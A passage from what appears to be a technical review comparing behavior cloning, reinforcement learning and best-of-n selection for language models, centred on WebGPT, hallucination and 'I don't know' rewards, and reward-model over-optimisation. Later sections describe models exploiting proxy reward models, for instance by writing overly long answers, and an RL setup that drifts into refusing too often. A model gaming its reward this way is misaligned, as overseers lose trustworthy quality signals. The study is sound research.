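| BC on 3,000 tasks, then RL on 1,000 others | 51.0 |

Using the last 1,000 tasks as demonstrations raised the model's score by 0.2 points, while using them for RL raised it by 5.7 points. Grading noise cannot explain the difference, because the final model's score varied by only 0.3 points when the same grader repeated the grading three times.

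The control was not very demanding, though, because adding demonstrations had almost stopped raising the BC score on this test. It rose only from 43.3 with 1,000 demonstrations to 44.9 with 2,000. On 100 held-out tasks like those in training, scored from 0 to 1, BC was still improving quickly, from 0.51 with 2,000 demonstrations to 0.62 with 4,000. More demonstrations might have compared better with RL there.

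RL training also used information beyond the tasks themselves. The model attempted each task four times, and a grader compared the results with a reference solution and a rubric, a written list of criteria. Pan and colleagues trained another version without the rubric in its reward, and it still scored 49.5, so most of the 5.7 points came from something other than the detailed criteria. Because no model was trained with RL alone, the experiment measures how much RL adds on top of BC but not how the two interact.

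Studies can give behavior cloning (BC) and reinforcement learning (RL) "the same data" in several senses. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. BC did clearly worse than RL outside mathematics when it was given one correct solution per problem, as is common, while RL made eight attempts at each. BC came close to RL when it was trained on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It did about as well as RL when it was trained on as many attempts as RL had made, about 138,000 including the wrong ones.

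BC beat RL mostly by copying solutions that RL had already found, so its win does not show that RL was unnecessary. BC's solutions came from a stronger model or from the RL-trained model itself, and the RL-trained model supplied 90% of them in the mixture with which BC finally beat RL. When Chaudhry instead took all the solutions from the untrained model and gave both methods the same number of attempts, RL stayed ahead by 8.4 points on easy puzzles and 9.2 on mixed ones.

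Researchers can also match the two steps by computing power or by the cost of human labelling. Researchers who report "matched data" should specify which of these they held equal.

### Matching the questions and the format

Training also gives a model practice with the type of question and the layout of the answer. This matters most when a program extracts the answer and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this practice equal in a study of abductive reasoning, the search for the explanation that best fits some evidence. In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily, and the model has to decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny.

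In one study, researchers applied behavior cloning (BC) and reinforcement learning (RL) to the same tasks, with the same answer format. In the simplest version of RL, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They tested the models on 11 tasks that were not part of the training.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BC on written-out reasoning | −0.4 | −0.4 |
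| RL, reward for correct answers | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| RL, same type of reward, general reasoning tasks | −0.8 | −1.7 |

*Average change from the untrained model, in percentage points.*

BC did not improve the scores, so familiarity with the questions and format was not enough. For the last row, the researchers tested whether RL on any reasoning problems would have helped. They used a similar number of examples and the same RL budget, but replaced the abductive tasks with deductive and general ones. The scores fell slightly, so the gain needed both RL and suitable tasks.

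This is good evidence about RL but weaker evidence about BC. Many of the original examples had no worked reasoning, so Salimi and colleagues generated it for the BC model to copy. BC left the model slightly worse than before, which makes it a weak baseline, and better demonstrations might have produced better results. The size of RL's gain again depended on the reward. When the researchers also rewarded the model for accounting for the evidence and for reasoning from evidence to explanation, the gains rose to 8.2 and 7.3 points.

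### A second reward model as judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to score the finished systems with a reward model instead. They should use a different reward model from the one the system has already used, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the original model overrates.

Nakano and colleagues trained a separate validation reward model on comparisons they had set aside. They used the original reward model to choose an answer and the validation model to score it. If the original model overrated an answer by chance, the validation model would usually not overrate it too.

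To estimate the average validation score of a best-of-n answer for many values of n, the researchers sampled N answers once, where N is at least n, and worked out what would happen in every possible group of n drawn from them. The simplest method would be to sample n answers, have the original model choose one, score it, and repeat with n new answers. That is wasteful, because with n = 64 each measurement takes 64 browsing sessions.

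Rank the answers by the original reward model's score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Answer Sᵢ wins a group if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank lower. There are i − 1 lower-ranked answers to choose those members from. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then Sᵢ wins C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups, and its share of wins is its weight in the average:

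Estimate = Σᵢ₌ₙᴺ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × V(Sᵢ)

where V is the validation score. Every group is itself a random sample of n answers, so the estimate is correct on average for the validation score.

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The validation scores below are invented.

| Answer | Pairs it wins | Weight | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| S₂ | 1 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
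| S₃ | 2 | 2/6 | 0.8 |
| S₄ | 3 | 3/6 | 0.5 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.55. A single answer averages 0.275, so choosing between two gains 0.275 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 57%. The same four answers give 0.575 for best-of-3 and 0.5 for best-of-4. The best-of-4 figure is lower because S₄, the answer the original model scores highest, is not the one the validation model scores highest. This is a small example of over-optimisation, which the original model's scores cannot show because they only go up as n grows.

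For n up to 64, the estimates predicted human preferences well. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic at large enough n, because selection would eventually over-optimise the validation model too. The two reward models learned from different comparisons, but these came from the same project and followed the same instructions, so the models probably share some errors, perhaps including a bias towards longer answers. As n grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that both models score too highly.

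The researchers relied on the validation model only for answers produced without RL, and used human raters to compare RL with BC. Best-of-n selects from the BC model's own answers, and most of the reward models' training data came from BC and best-of-n systems. RL, however, changes the model and can shift it towards answers unlike those in either reward model's training data. On such answers, both models' scores may be wrong in the same direction.

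### What no ablation removes

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what is lost, but even with all these controls, it is hard to remove everything that came from demonstrations. The "untrained" arms above are often untrained only on the task being studied. For example, the Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models in the chemistry study were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that pretraining data are also too opaque for outsiders to tell what RL adds. They therefore use a fully controlled setting in which they can vary each stage of training separately.

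The reward can also carry information from the demonstrations. In the chemistry study, the researchers made the demonstrations from correct sequences, and the program that computed the reward used the same sequences. Without behavior cloning (BC), the model therefore still learned from those sequences through the reward.

A learned reward model connects RL more closely to the demonstrations. WebGPT's reward model started from the behavior cloning (BC) model, so even if the researchers had started RL from plain GPT-3, the demonstrations would still have influenced it through the reward model. An "RL only" arm would need a reward model that started from GPT-3 and learned from answers by models that had never seen a demonstration, but in WebGPT's browser such models would not have produced any answers to compare. The reward model also influenced the BC baseline, because the researchers used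 its scores to help choose the baseline's number of epochs and temperature.

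## What demonstrations contribute and where they stop

Demonstrations are hard to remove from a system partly because RL depends on them for its first successes. For example, if a browsing session takes ten valid commands in a row to reach an answer, and the model gets each command right one time in ten, only one session in ten billion would produce an answer for the reward model to score. If demonstrations raise the success rate per command to 95%, about 60% of sessions reach an answer, and RL can start to favour the better answers.

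A demonstration is also much more specific than a comparison. A recorded WebGPT session shows the correct form of every command, a sensible point to stop browsing, and how to cite numbered passages in a paragraph. A comparison gives only a judgment on two finished answers, and it takes many comparisons to find out which of the steps behind those answers were good.

However, a demonstration does not show how good it is. Nakano and colleagues also collected comparisons because they thought training on demonstrations alone was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance.

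### The 50% ceiling

The reasoning behind that expectation has four steps:

1. The BC loss is lowest when the model gives every action the same probability as the demonstrators do in that situation.
2. A model that matched them perfectly would write answers from the same distribution as theirs.
3. When raters compare two answers from the same distribution, neither side has an advantage, so the preference rate is 50%.
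4. Real models match their demonstrators imperfectly, and the imperfections make their answers worse.

If all four hold, raters will prefer a model trained only by imitation to its demonstrators at most half the time. Nakano and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they credit human feedback for the fact that raters preferred WebGPT's answers to its demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

The first three steps are nearly mathematical facts. The fourth is an assumption, which fails if the model is what Nakano and colleagues call a "less noisy policy" than the people it copies. Suppose a session has ten steps and a demonstrator has a 10% chance of making a slip at each one. The demonstrator completes 35% of sessions without a slip. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly, and samples at WebGPT's temperature of 0.8, slips at 6% of steps and completes 54% of sessions without a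 slip. If raters always prefer a clean session to a flawed one and are otherwise indifferent, they prefer this model to its demonstrators about 59% of the time. So imitation could in principle have produced WebGPT's 56%.

Lowering the sampling temperature only reduces mistakes that most demonstrators avoid. If 60% of them open the first search result without reading the others, a lower temperature makes the habit more common, and at a temperature of zero the model does it every time.

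The exception seems not to have applied in WebGPT. Even with a tuned temperature, the BC model's answers were preferred to its demonstrators' answers only an estimated 37% of the time or about that. The model lost more through imperfect imitation than it gained by being less noisy. Since it was still some way below its demonstrators, the ceiling they set was not what limited it, and more demonstrations might have helped.

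### Choosing better demonstrations

The ceiling is relative to whoever supplied the demonstrations, so developers can raise it by selecting better demonstrations. Suppose they collect two demonstrations for every question, keep the better one, and compare it with a fresh demonstration from the same people. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the one they kept is better than the fresh one two times out of three. A perfect copy of the filtered demonstrations would therefore have a preference rate of 67% against the unfiltered ones.

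That figure is for a judge who always picks the better of the two, but real raters often disagree. More importantly, filtering requires someone to judge which is better, which is the same kind of information as WebGPT's comparisons. A filtered BC model that beats its demonstrators has therefore not done so by imitation alone.

Demonstrations from a stronger model raise the ceiling on performance without any filtering. Pan and colleagues' office-work model copied Claude Opus 4.5, so its ceiling was Claude's performance, regardless of how well a person would have done. A small model with a strong teacher may stay so far below the ceiling that the limit doesn't matter.

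### What more demonstrations would have bought

Nakano and colleagues trained BC models on different fractions of their demonstrations and scored the answers with the validation reward model. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points. Dividing the gains from the reward model by 0.13 therefore gives roughly how many doublings would have had the same effect.

| Target | Gain over the BC model | Doublings | Demonstrations needed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
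|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (58% preference) | 0.32 | 2.5 | 35,000 | 8,700 |
| Level with the demonstrators | about 0.5 | 3.8 | 90,000 | 22,000 |
| Best-of-64 (68% preference) | 0.75 | 5.8 | 345,000 | 86,000 |

Nobody has tested these calculations by experiment. They assume that the trend continues far beyond the 6,209 demonstrations OpenAI collected, to more than fifty times that number in the last row. They also mix two scales, because the 0.13 is a score from the validation model while the gains come from human preferences. This is probably the smaller problem, since the validation model predicted human preferences well for systems without RL.

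The extrapolation is much more doubtful. In Pan and colleagues' study, extra demonstrations had almost stopped improving results on GDPval by 4,000. If the ceiling argument is roughly right, WebGPT's trend would have flattened at around 90,000 demonstrations, as the model approached its demonstrators. RL's gain lies below that point, so demonstrations could perhaps have matched it with a large enough labelling budget. But perhaps no number of ordinary demonstrations could have matched the gain from best-of-64, which lies above that point.

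The raters' time would have achieved less if they had spent it on demonstrations instead of comparisons. The 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model took about 2,700 hours, enough for some 10,700 more demonstrations. These would have increased the total by 1.4 doublings, to about 16,900. The resulting model would have gained 0.19 points and been preferred to the actual BC model about 55% of the time. Using all 3,600 hours of comparison time for demonstrations would have raised this only to about 56%. The same labour gave 58% through RL and 68% through best-of-64.

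RL's advantage here is too small to rely on because the estimate is rough. Best-of-64 has a clear advantage, but it needs 64 browsing sessions per question, while a BC model trained on more demonstrations would need one.

### Dividing a budget between the two kinds of data

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this trade-off with more than 1,000 training runs. They gave each run a fixed number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and primary-school mathematics.

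They did not use RL. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on comparisons without building a reward model and without having the model write any answers during training. Its loss for one comparison is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before DPO began. This is the usual reward model loss with a different score. The score of an answer is now β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since DPO began. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the model's implied chance that a rater prefers the first is about 53%. To lower the loss, training has to push the two probabilities further apart.

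With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Demonstrations made up 28% of WebGPT's training data, which is close to the better of these two mixtures.

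Leaving out demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics. DPO applied straight to the pretrained model brought only modest gains there, but first spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results by 15 to 20%. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the models' answers. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for worked steps. DPO alone produced some step-by-step working, but not in the required format. A thousand demonstrations taught the model to show its steps in that format, and the comparisons could then improve the answers further. On instruction following, the benefit of adding a few demonstrations was more gradual.

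This is a milder version of what happened with WebGPT's commands. The pretrained model could write worked solutions but rarely did so unprompted, and DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model. Weakening the penalty helped a little, which fits this explanation.

The best way to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons also depends on their relative price. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each comparison, a ratio of two to one. For human labour, they found published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. In WebGPT, a demonstration took 15 minutes and a comparison 10, a ratio of 1.5. Within this range of ratios, it was better to spend most of a larger budget on comparisons, after some initial demonstrations. Spending on demonstrations was better only when the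 budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RL collects new ones as the model changes, so the best mixture might be different for RL. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

### The argument that imitation teaches fabrication

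Another objection to imitation is that demonstrators may know facts the model doesn't, as Gao (2021) pointed out in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A knowledgeable person seldom needs to ask a question or look something up. A model that copies this person will do so just as seldom, guess what it doesn't know, and then continue as confidently as if it had known.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lead author of the PPO paper and co-author of WebGPT, developed the argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023. The university released a recording as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a detailed report of the talk by The Decoder, a technology news site, the argument runs as follows:

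1. Pretraining stores facts in the network, and fine-tuning mostly teaches the model what to do with them. If the model has already stored the genre of Star Wars, then training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to give correct answers.
2. The people who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has stored. They may include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film when the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining data.
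3. Training on that question teaches the model to answer without knowing, which is to say, to make things up. Training it to decline questions it could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows.
4. For simple questions at least, models can estimate whether they know the answer.
5. Demonstrations can teach a model to express doubt, and RL can teach it when to do so, because the reward depends on whether its own answer was right.

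The last step comes down to a small calculation. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right, and let the rewards be a for a right answer, b for "I don't know" and c for a wrong one. Answering earns more on average when p × a + (1 − p) × c is greater than b, or

p > (b − c) / (a − c)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, the threshold falls to zero and the model does best by always guessing. The behavior cloning (BC) loss sets no such threshold.

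In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) draws the stronger conclusion that developers must use RL to get truthful answers from a model's own knowledge. Goldberg limits this to questions without a supplied text, because when the model summarizes a document, the document contains the facts and imitation is safe. Goldberg also counts any method with an external score as RL, which would include best-of-n.

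Readers raised two objections in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One was that ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network, so a model trained on the "Solo" question might simply learn the fact, as it would in pretraining. The other was that InstructGPT's supervised models made things up less than its PPO models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. A point in Schulman's lecture may explain such results: reward models trained on rankings predict which answer people prefer but give little indication of how much more correct it is, and labellers may lack the information to check it.

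### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether a model can learn new facts from fine-tuning. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the model's 170 answers to the question, collected using ten prompts, was right. They then fine-tuned the model on varying mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, so that correct answers had to come from pretraining.

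| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Known, but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The first objection is partly right, because the model did learn the unknown facts after enough passes through the data. But it learned them slowly, and after 50 passes over unknown facts alone, it could answer only 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously known very well.

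The practical risk depends on how long training continues, because the unknown examples did harm only once the model had learned them. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data then made almost no difference.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data left out the new facts.

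These results support part of Schulman's argument. Schulman claims that the model learns to guess when it doesn't know, but the experiments show it giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right, which looks more like forgetting or interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that also suggests this explanation, finding that after a model learns a new fact, the name in the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues think a habit of ungrounded answering is the more likely cause, because accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, though both explanations could be true.

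They also tested a remedy that uses imitation alone. In a mixture with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, while the model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. With the replaced answers, longer training also stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

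Imitation can teach a model to express doubt, provided that the demonstrations fit what that particular model knows. A human demonstrator cannot supply information about what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues obtained it by sampling answers from the model and checking them, as is also done in RL.

### Whether models learn to guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) more directly tested models' tendency to guess. They hypothesized that a model responds to an unfamiliar question with the kind of response it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning.

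In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The first copy was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on random questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. The copies therefore learned to decline unfamiliar questions in particular only when the "I don't know" answers in the training data were attached to such questions.

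In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the model copied the pattern of answers in its training data. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, its guesses on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues then trained with PPO, using rewards of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also earned −3, but declined to answer when it earned 0. By the formula above, the second reward makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 60% likely to be right. RL taught models to guess just as readily as imitation had when the reward gave them no reason to decline.

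There is usually no simple way to check whether a long answer is correct, so a reward model has to judge it, and reward models have gaps in their knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that the smaller reward model could not recognize as true. This reward model learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, much as a model trained by behavior cloning learns to make them. They trained another on answers by Llama 2 itself. Unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so this "conservative" reward model learned to give them low scores.

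| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 47% | 45% |
| BC, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| BC, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative RL model made at least as many true claims as the BC model and far fewer false ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the BC model placed it in a particular town and named the two sisters, while the RL model wrote only that it was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. An automatic fact-checker had labelled the training data for both RL models' reward models, so the comparison shows the combined effect of RL and this extra information.

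### When to say "I don't know"

RL is less obviously needed if imitation can teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and RL on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Wrong | Right | Declined |
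|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| BC on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| BC with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| BC on the model's own selected responses | 56.8% | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| RL, 1 if right and −1 otherwise | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| RL, 1 if right, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

As Schulman predicted, behavior cloning on correct answers made the model stop declining to answer altogether, and its wrong answers rose by 22 points. RL that rewarded only correct answers also eliminated "I don't know" responses, but it produced more correct answers than any other method.

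The most informative comparison is between BC and RL, the two methods that declined nearly half the questions. BC got 19.9% right and RL 31.0%, so RL was much better at choosing which questions to decline. Some of this difference may be due to the labels that BC copied. Wei and colleagues treated a fact as unknown only if all 256 of the model's attempts were wrong. If even one attempt was right, the label was the correct answer, which trains the model to answer when it is almost certain to be wrong. The RL reward favors answering only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. BC with a stricter definition of "known" might have closed some of the gap.

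Access to documents reduces the damage from BC, as Goldberg's distinction would suggest. When the Llama model could read retrieved documents, BC on correct answers raised its share of wrong answers by only 5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the increase was 13 points with documents and 17 without, so retrieval protected it only partly. WebGPT's BC model and its demonstrators both wrote from quoted passages, so the model should have been less prone to the problem than one answering from memory. Nakano and colleagues report that the remaining false statements were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining sources, and seldom wild inventions.

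Other work confirms that the choice of reward matters more than the use of RL itself. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), RL with a reward for factual accuracy turned 20 to 50% of previously wrong short answers into "I do not know" and left most correct answers unchanged. RL with a general quality score from another language model made long answers less factual.

RL can also teach a model to decline too often. *KARL* (2026) examines the same three-way reward that Wei and colleagues used, again with GRPO. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard question, of which seven are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is −0.875, so the one refusal scores well above average and training makes refusals more likely. The model may face many such questions early in training. If it starts declining every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so GRPO provides no learning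 signal and the model never finds the correct answers it might have reached with more practice.

Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse in this way, so the outcome is not inevitable. It probably depends on how often the model is right when RL begins. The opposite problem is also possible. Goldberg notes that if a model never says "I don't know", RL has no refusals to reward, and suggests starting with demonstrations that include some refusals.

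## Reinforcement learning compared with choosing the best of many answers

In WebGPT, RL and best-of-64 used the same reward model. Raters preferred RL answers to the BC model's 58% of the time, and best-of-64 answers to the BC model's 68% of the time. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much of the gain depends on RL and how much comes from simply having a reward model.

Answering questions with best-of-64 can soon use more compute than training with RL. The 175B RL run produced about 1.2 million commands and stretches of answer. If every browsing session ran to its limit of 100 actions, best-of-64 would produce as many in about 180 questions. RL also has to compute updates to the model, so best-of-64 would take more than 180 questions to use as much compute, but a service with many users would still need much less compute with RL. Nakano and colleagues found RL useful mainly when little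 compute was available for each question.

### Why best-of-64 did better in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why best-of-64 beat RL and why combining the two added little. They did not test any of these reasons separately, but some of their other results and some later work are relevant to them.

Having 64 attempts instead of one surely explains part of the advantage of choosing the best answer, but it cannot explain all of it. When the reward model chose from equal numbers of answers from the RL model and the BC model, RL's lead nearly disappeared. If only the number of attempts mattered, the RL model should have stayed ahead.

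Another reason is that the web is unpredictable. A model has to decide which search result to open before it knows what is on the page. RL can teach it to pick more promising links, but some promising links lead to poor pages. If each session has a 20% chance of finding an excellent source, 64 sessions are almost certain to include one that does. The reward model scores the answers after the browsing is over, so the choice among them can take into account what each session found.

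The reward model's training data may also have favoured best-of-n. Most of it came from BC and best-of-n systems, so the reward model was more likely to overrate the unfamiliar answers that RL could produce.

RL also needs far more tuning than best-of-n. For the 175B model, human raters compared only a couple of stopping points, because such evaluations were noisy and expensive. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

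The last reason applies when the two methods are combined. RL makes a model's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from. Suppose one model's answers always score 0.6, while another's score 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one attempt each, the first model does better, because the second averages 0.5. With the best of four answers, the first still scores 0.6, but the second averages 0.94. RL optimises the average score of single answers, so it would favour the first model even if the developer planned to use best-of-four.

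### How far each method moves the model

KL divergence gives one way to compare the two methods, because best-of-n also changes the distribution of answers that users see, even though it leaves the model alone. The usual formula for this change is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of the BC model's possible answers to a question whose reward is no higher than that of a particular answer. The best of n samples ranks at or below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by the slope of uⁿ, which is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

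With n = 64, the best answers become 64 times as likely, and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely. Only about the top 6% of answers become more likely, and an average answer is almost never chosen.

| n | KL from the BC model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 440,000 | 12.0 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples we take, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, a change of log 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close when the model seldom gives the same answer twice, which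 is probably true of long browsing sessions.

Nakano and colleagues stopped their RL runs at 10.5 nats per episode for the 760M model, 6.8 for the 13B model and roughly 12 for the 175B model. RL therefore moved the 175B model almost four times as far as best-of-64 did, but gained less than half as much in human preference. Best-of-n would need about 440,000 samples per question to move the model as far as RL did.

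KL divergence counts every change in the model, whether or not it affects the reward, so RL's larger divergence does not show that it optimised much harder against the reward model and overshot. If the BC model opens one answer in a thousand with a certain stock phrase, and RL makes it open every answer that way, this change alone adds 6.9 nats without improving the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their runs without a KL penalty, RL's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

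The contrast does show that the PPO run made poor use of its 12 nats. RL with a KL penalty has a known best solution, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β the penalty per nat, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. No other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher average reward. If the rewards follow a bell curve, this ideal policy raises the average by √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is 4.9 at 12 nats and 2.5 at 3.2 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-64. Best-of-64 itself raises the average by about 2.3, so it is close to the best possible result for its KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also analyses how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal RL policy.

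An ideal RL run at 12 nats would thus have raised the reward model's score about twice as much as best-of-64. Either PPO fell far short of that, or it raised the score in ways that raters did not value. We cannot determine which from the preference rates alone. The comparison is also a little unfair to RL in the browser, because best-of-64 benefits from pages that turn out well by luck, which no policy can predict.

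Even with best-of-64, human raters preferred the chosen answer only 68% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show that, by the reward model's scores, best-of-n beats a single fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 64 that limit is 98.5%, and the true figure is close to it if answers rarely repeat. Disagreement among raters explains some of the difference between 68% and this figure, but some must come from error in the reward model.

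### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using RL or best-of-n, and measured how the gold model's score changed.

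The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast the real gains come at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces them (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. By d = 5, the whole gain would be lost. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

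Gao and colleagues discuss two kinds of error behind these curves. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, and both follow bell curves, then half of any increase in the score is real and half is luck. This noise makes the gains smaller than they look but never makes the answers worse, so a fall in true quality must have another cause. The most likely one is that optimisation pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

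More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did little better than chance. WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons were well above that threshold, but the threshold was found on short written instructions and may not carry over to browsing. Surprisingly, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made the RL run settle earlier, but stopping the run early would have done just as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

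RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. At first RL needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. It did so even though the proxies had learned only from the starting model's answers, which should have favoured best-of-n. This result counts somewhat against the idea that the reward model's training data explain RL's poor showing in WebGPT, though the gold model was not a human and the task had no browser. However, the researchers report similar curves from the WebGPT environment.

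If the training data are the problem, developers can collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under the RL formula, splitting a run into k equal stretches, each with a fresh reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final score. This assumes that α and β stay the same from one stretch to the next, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

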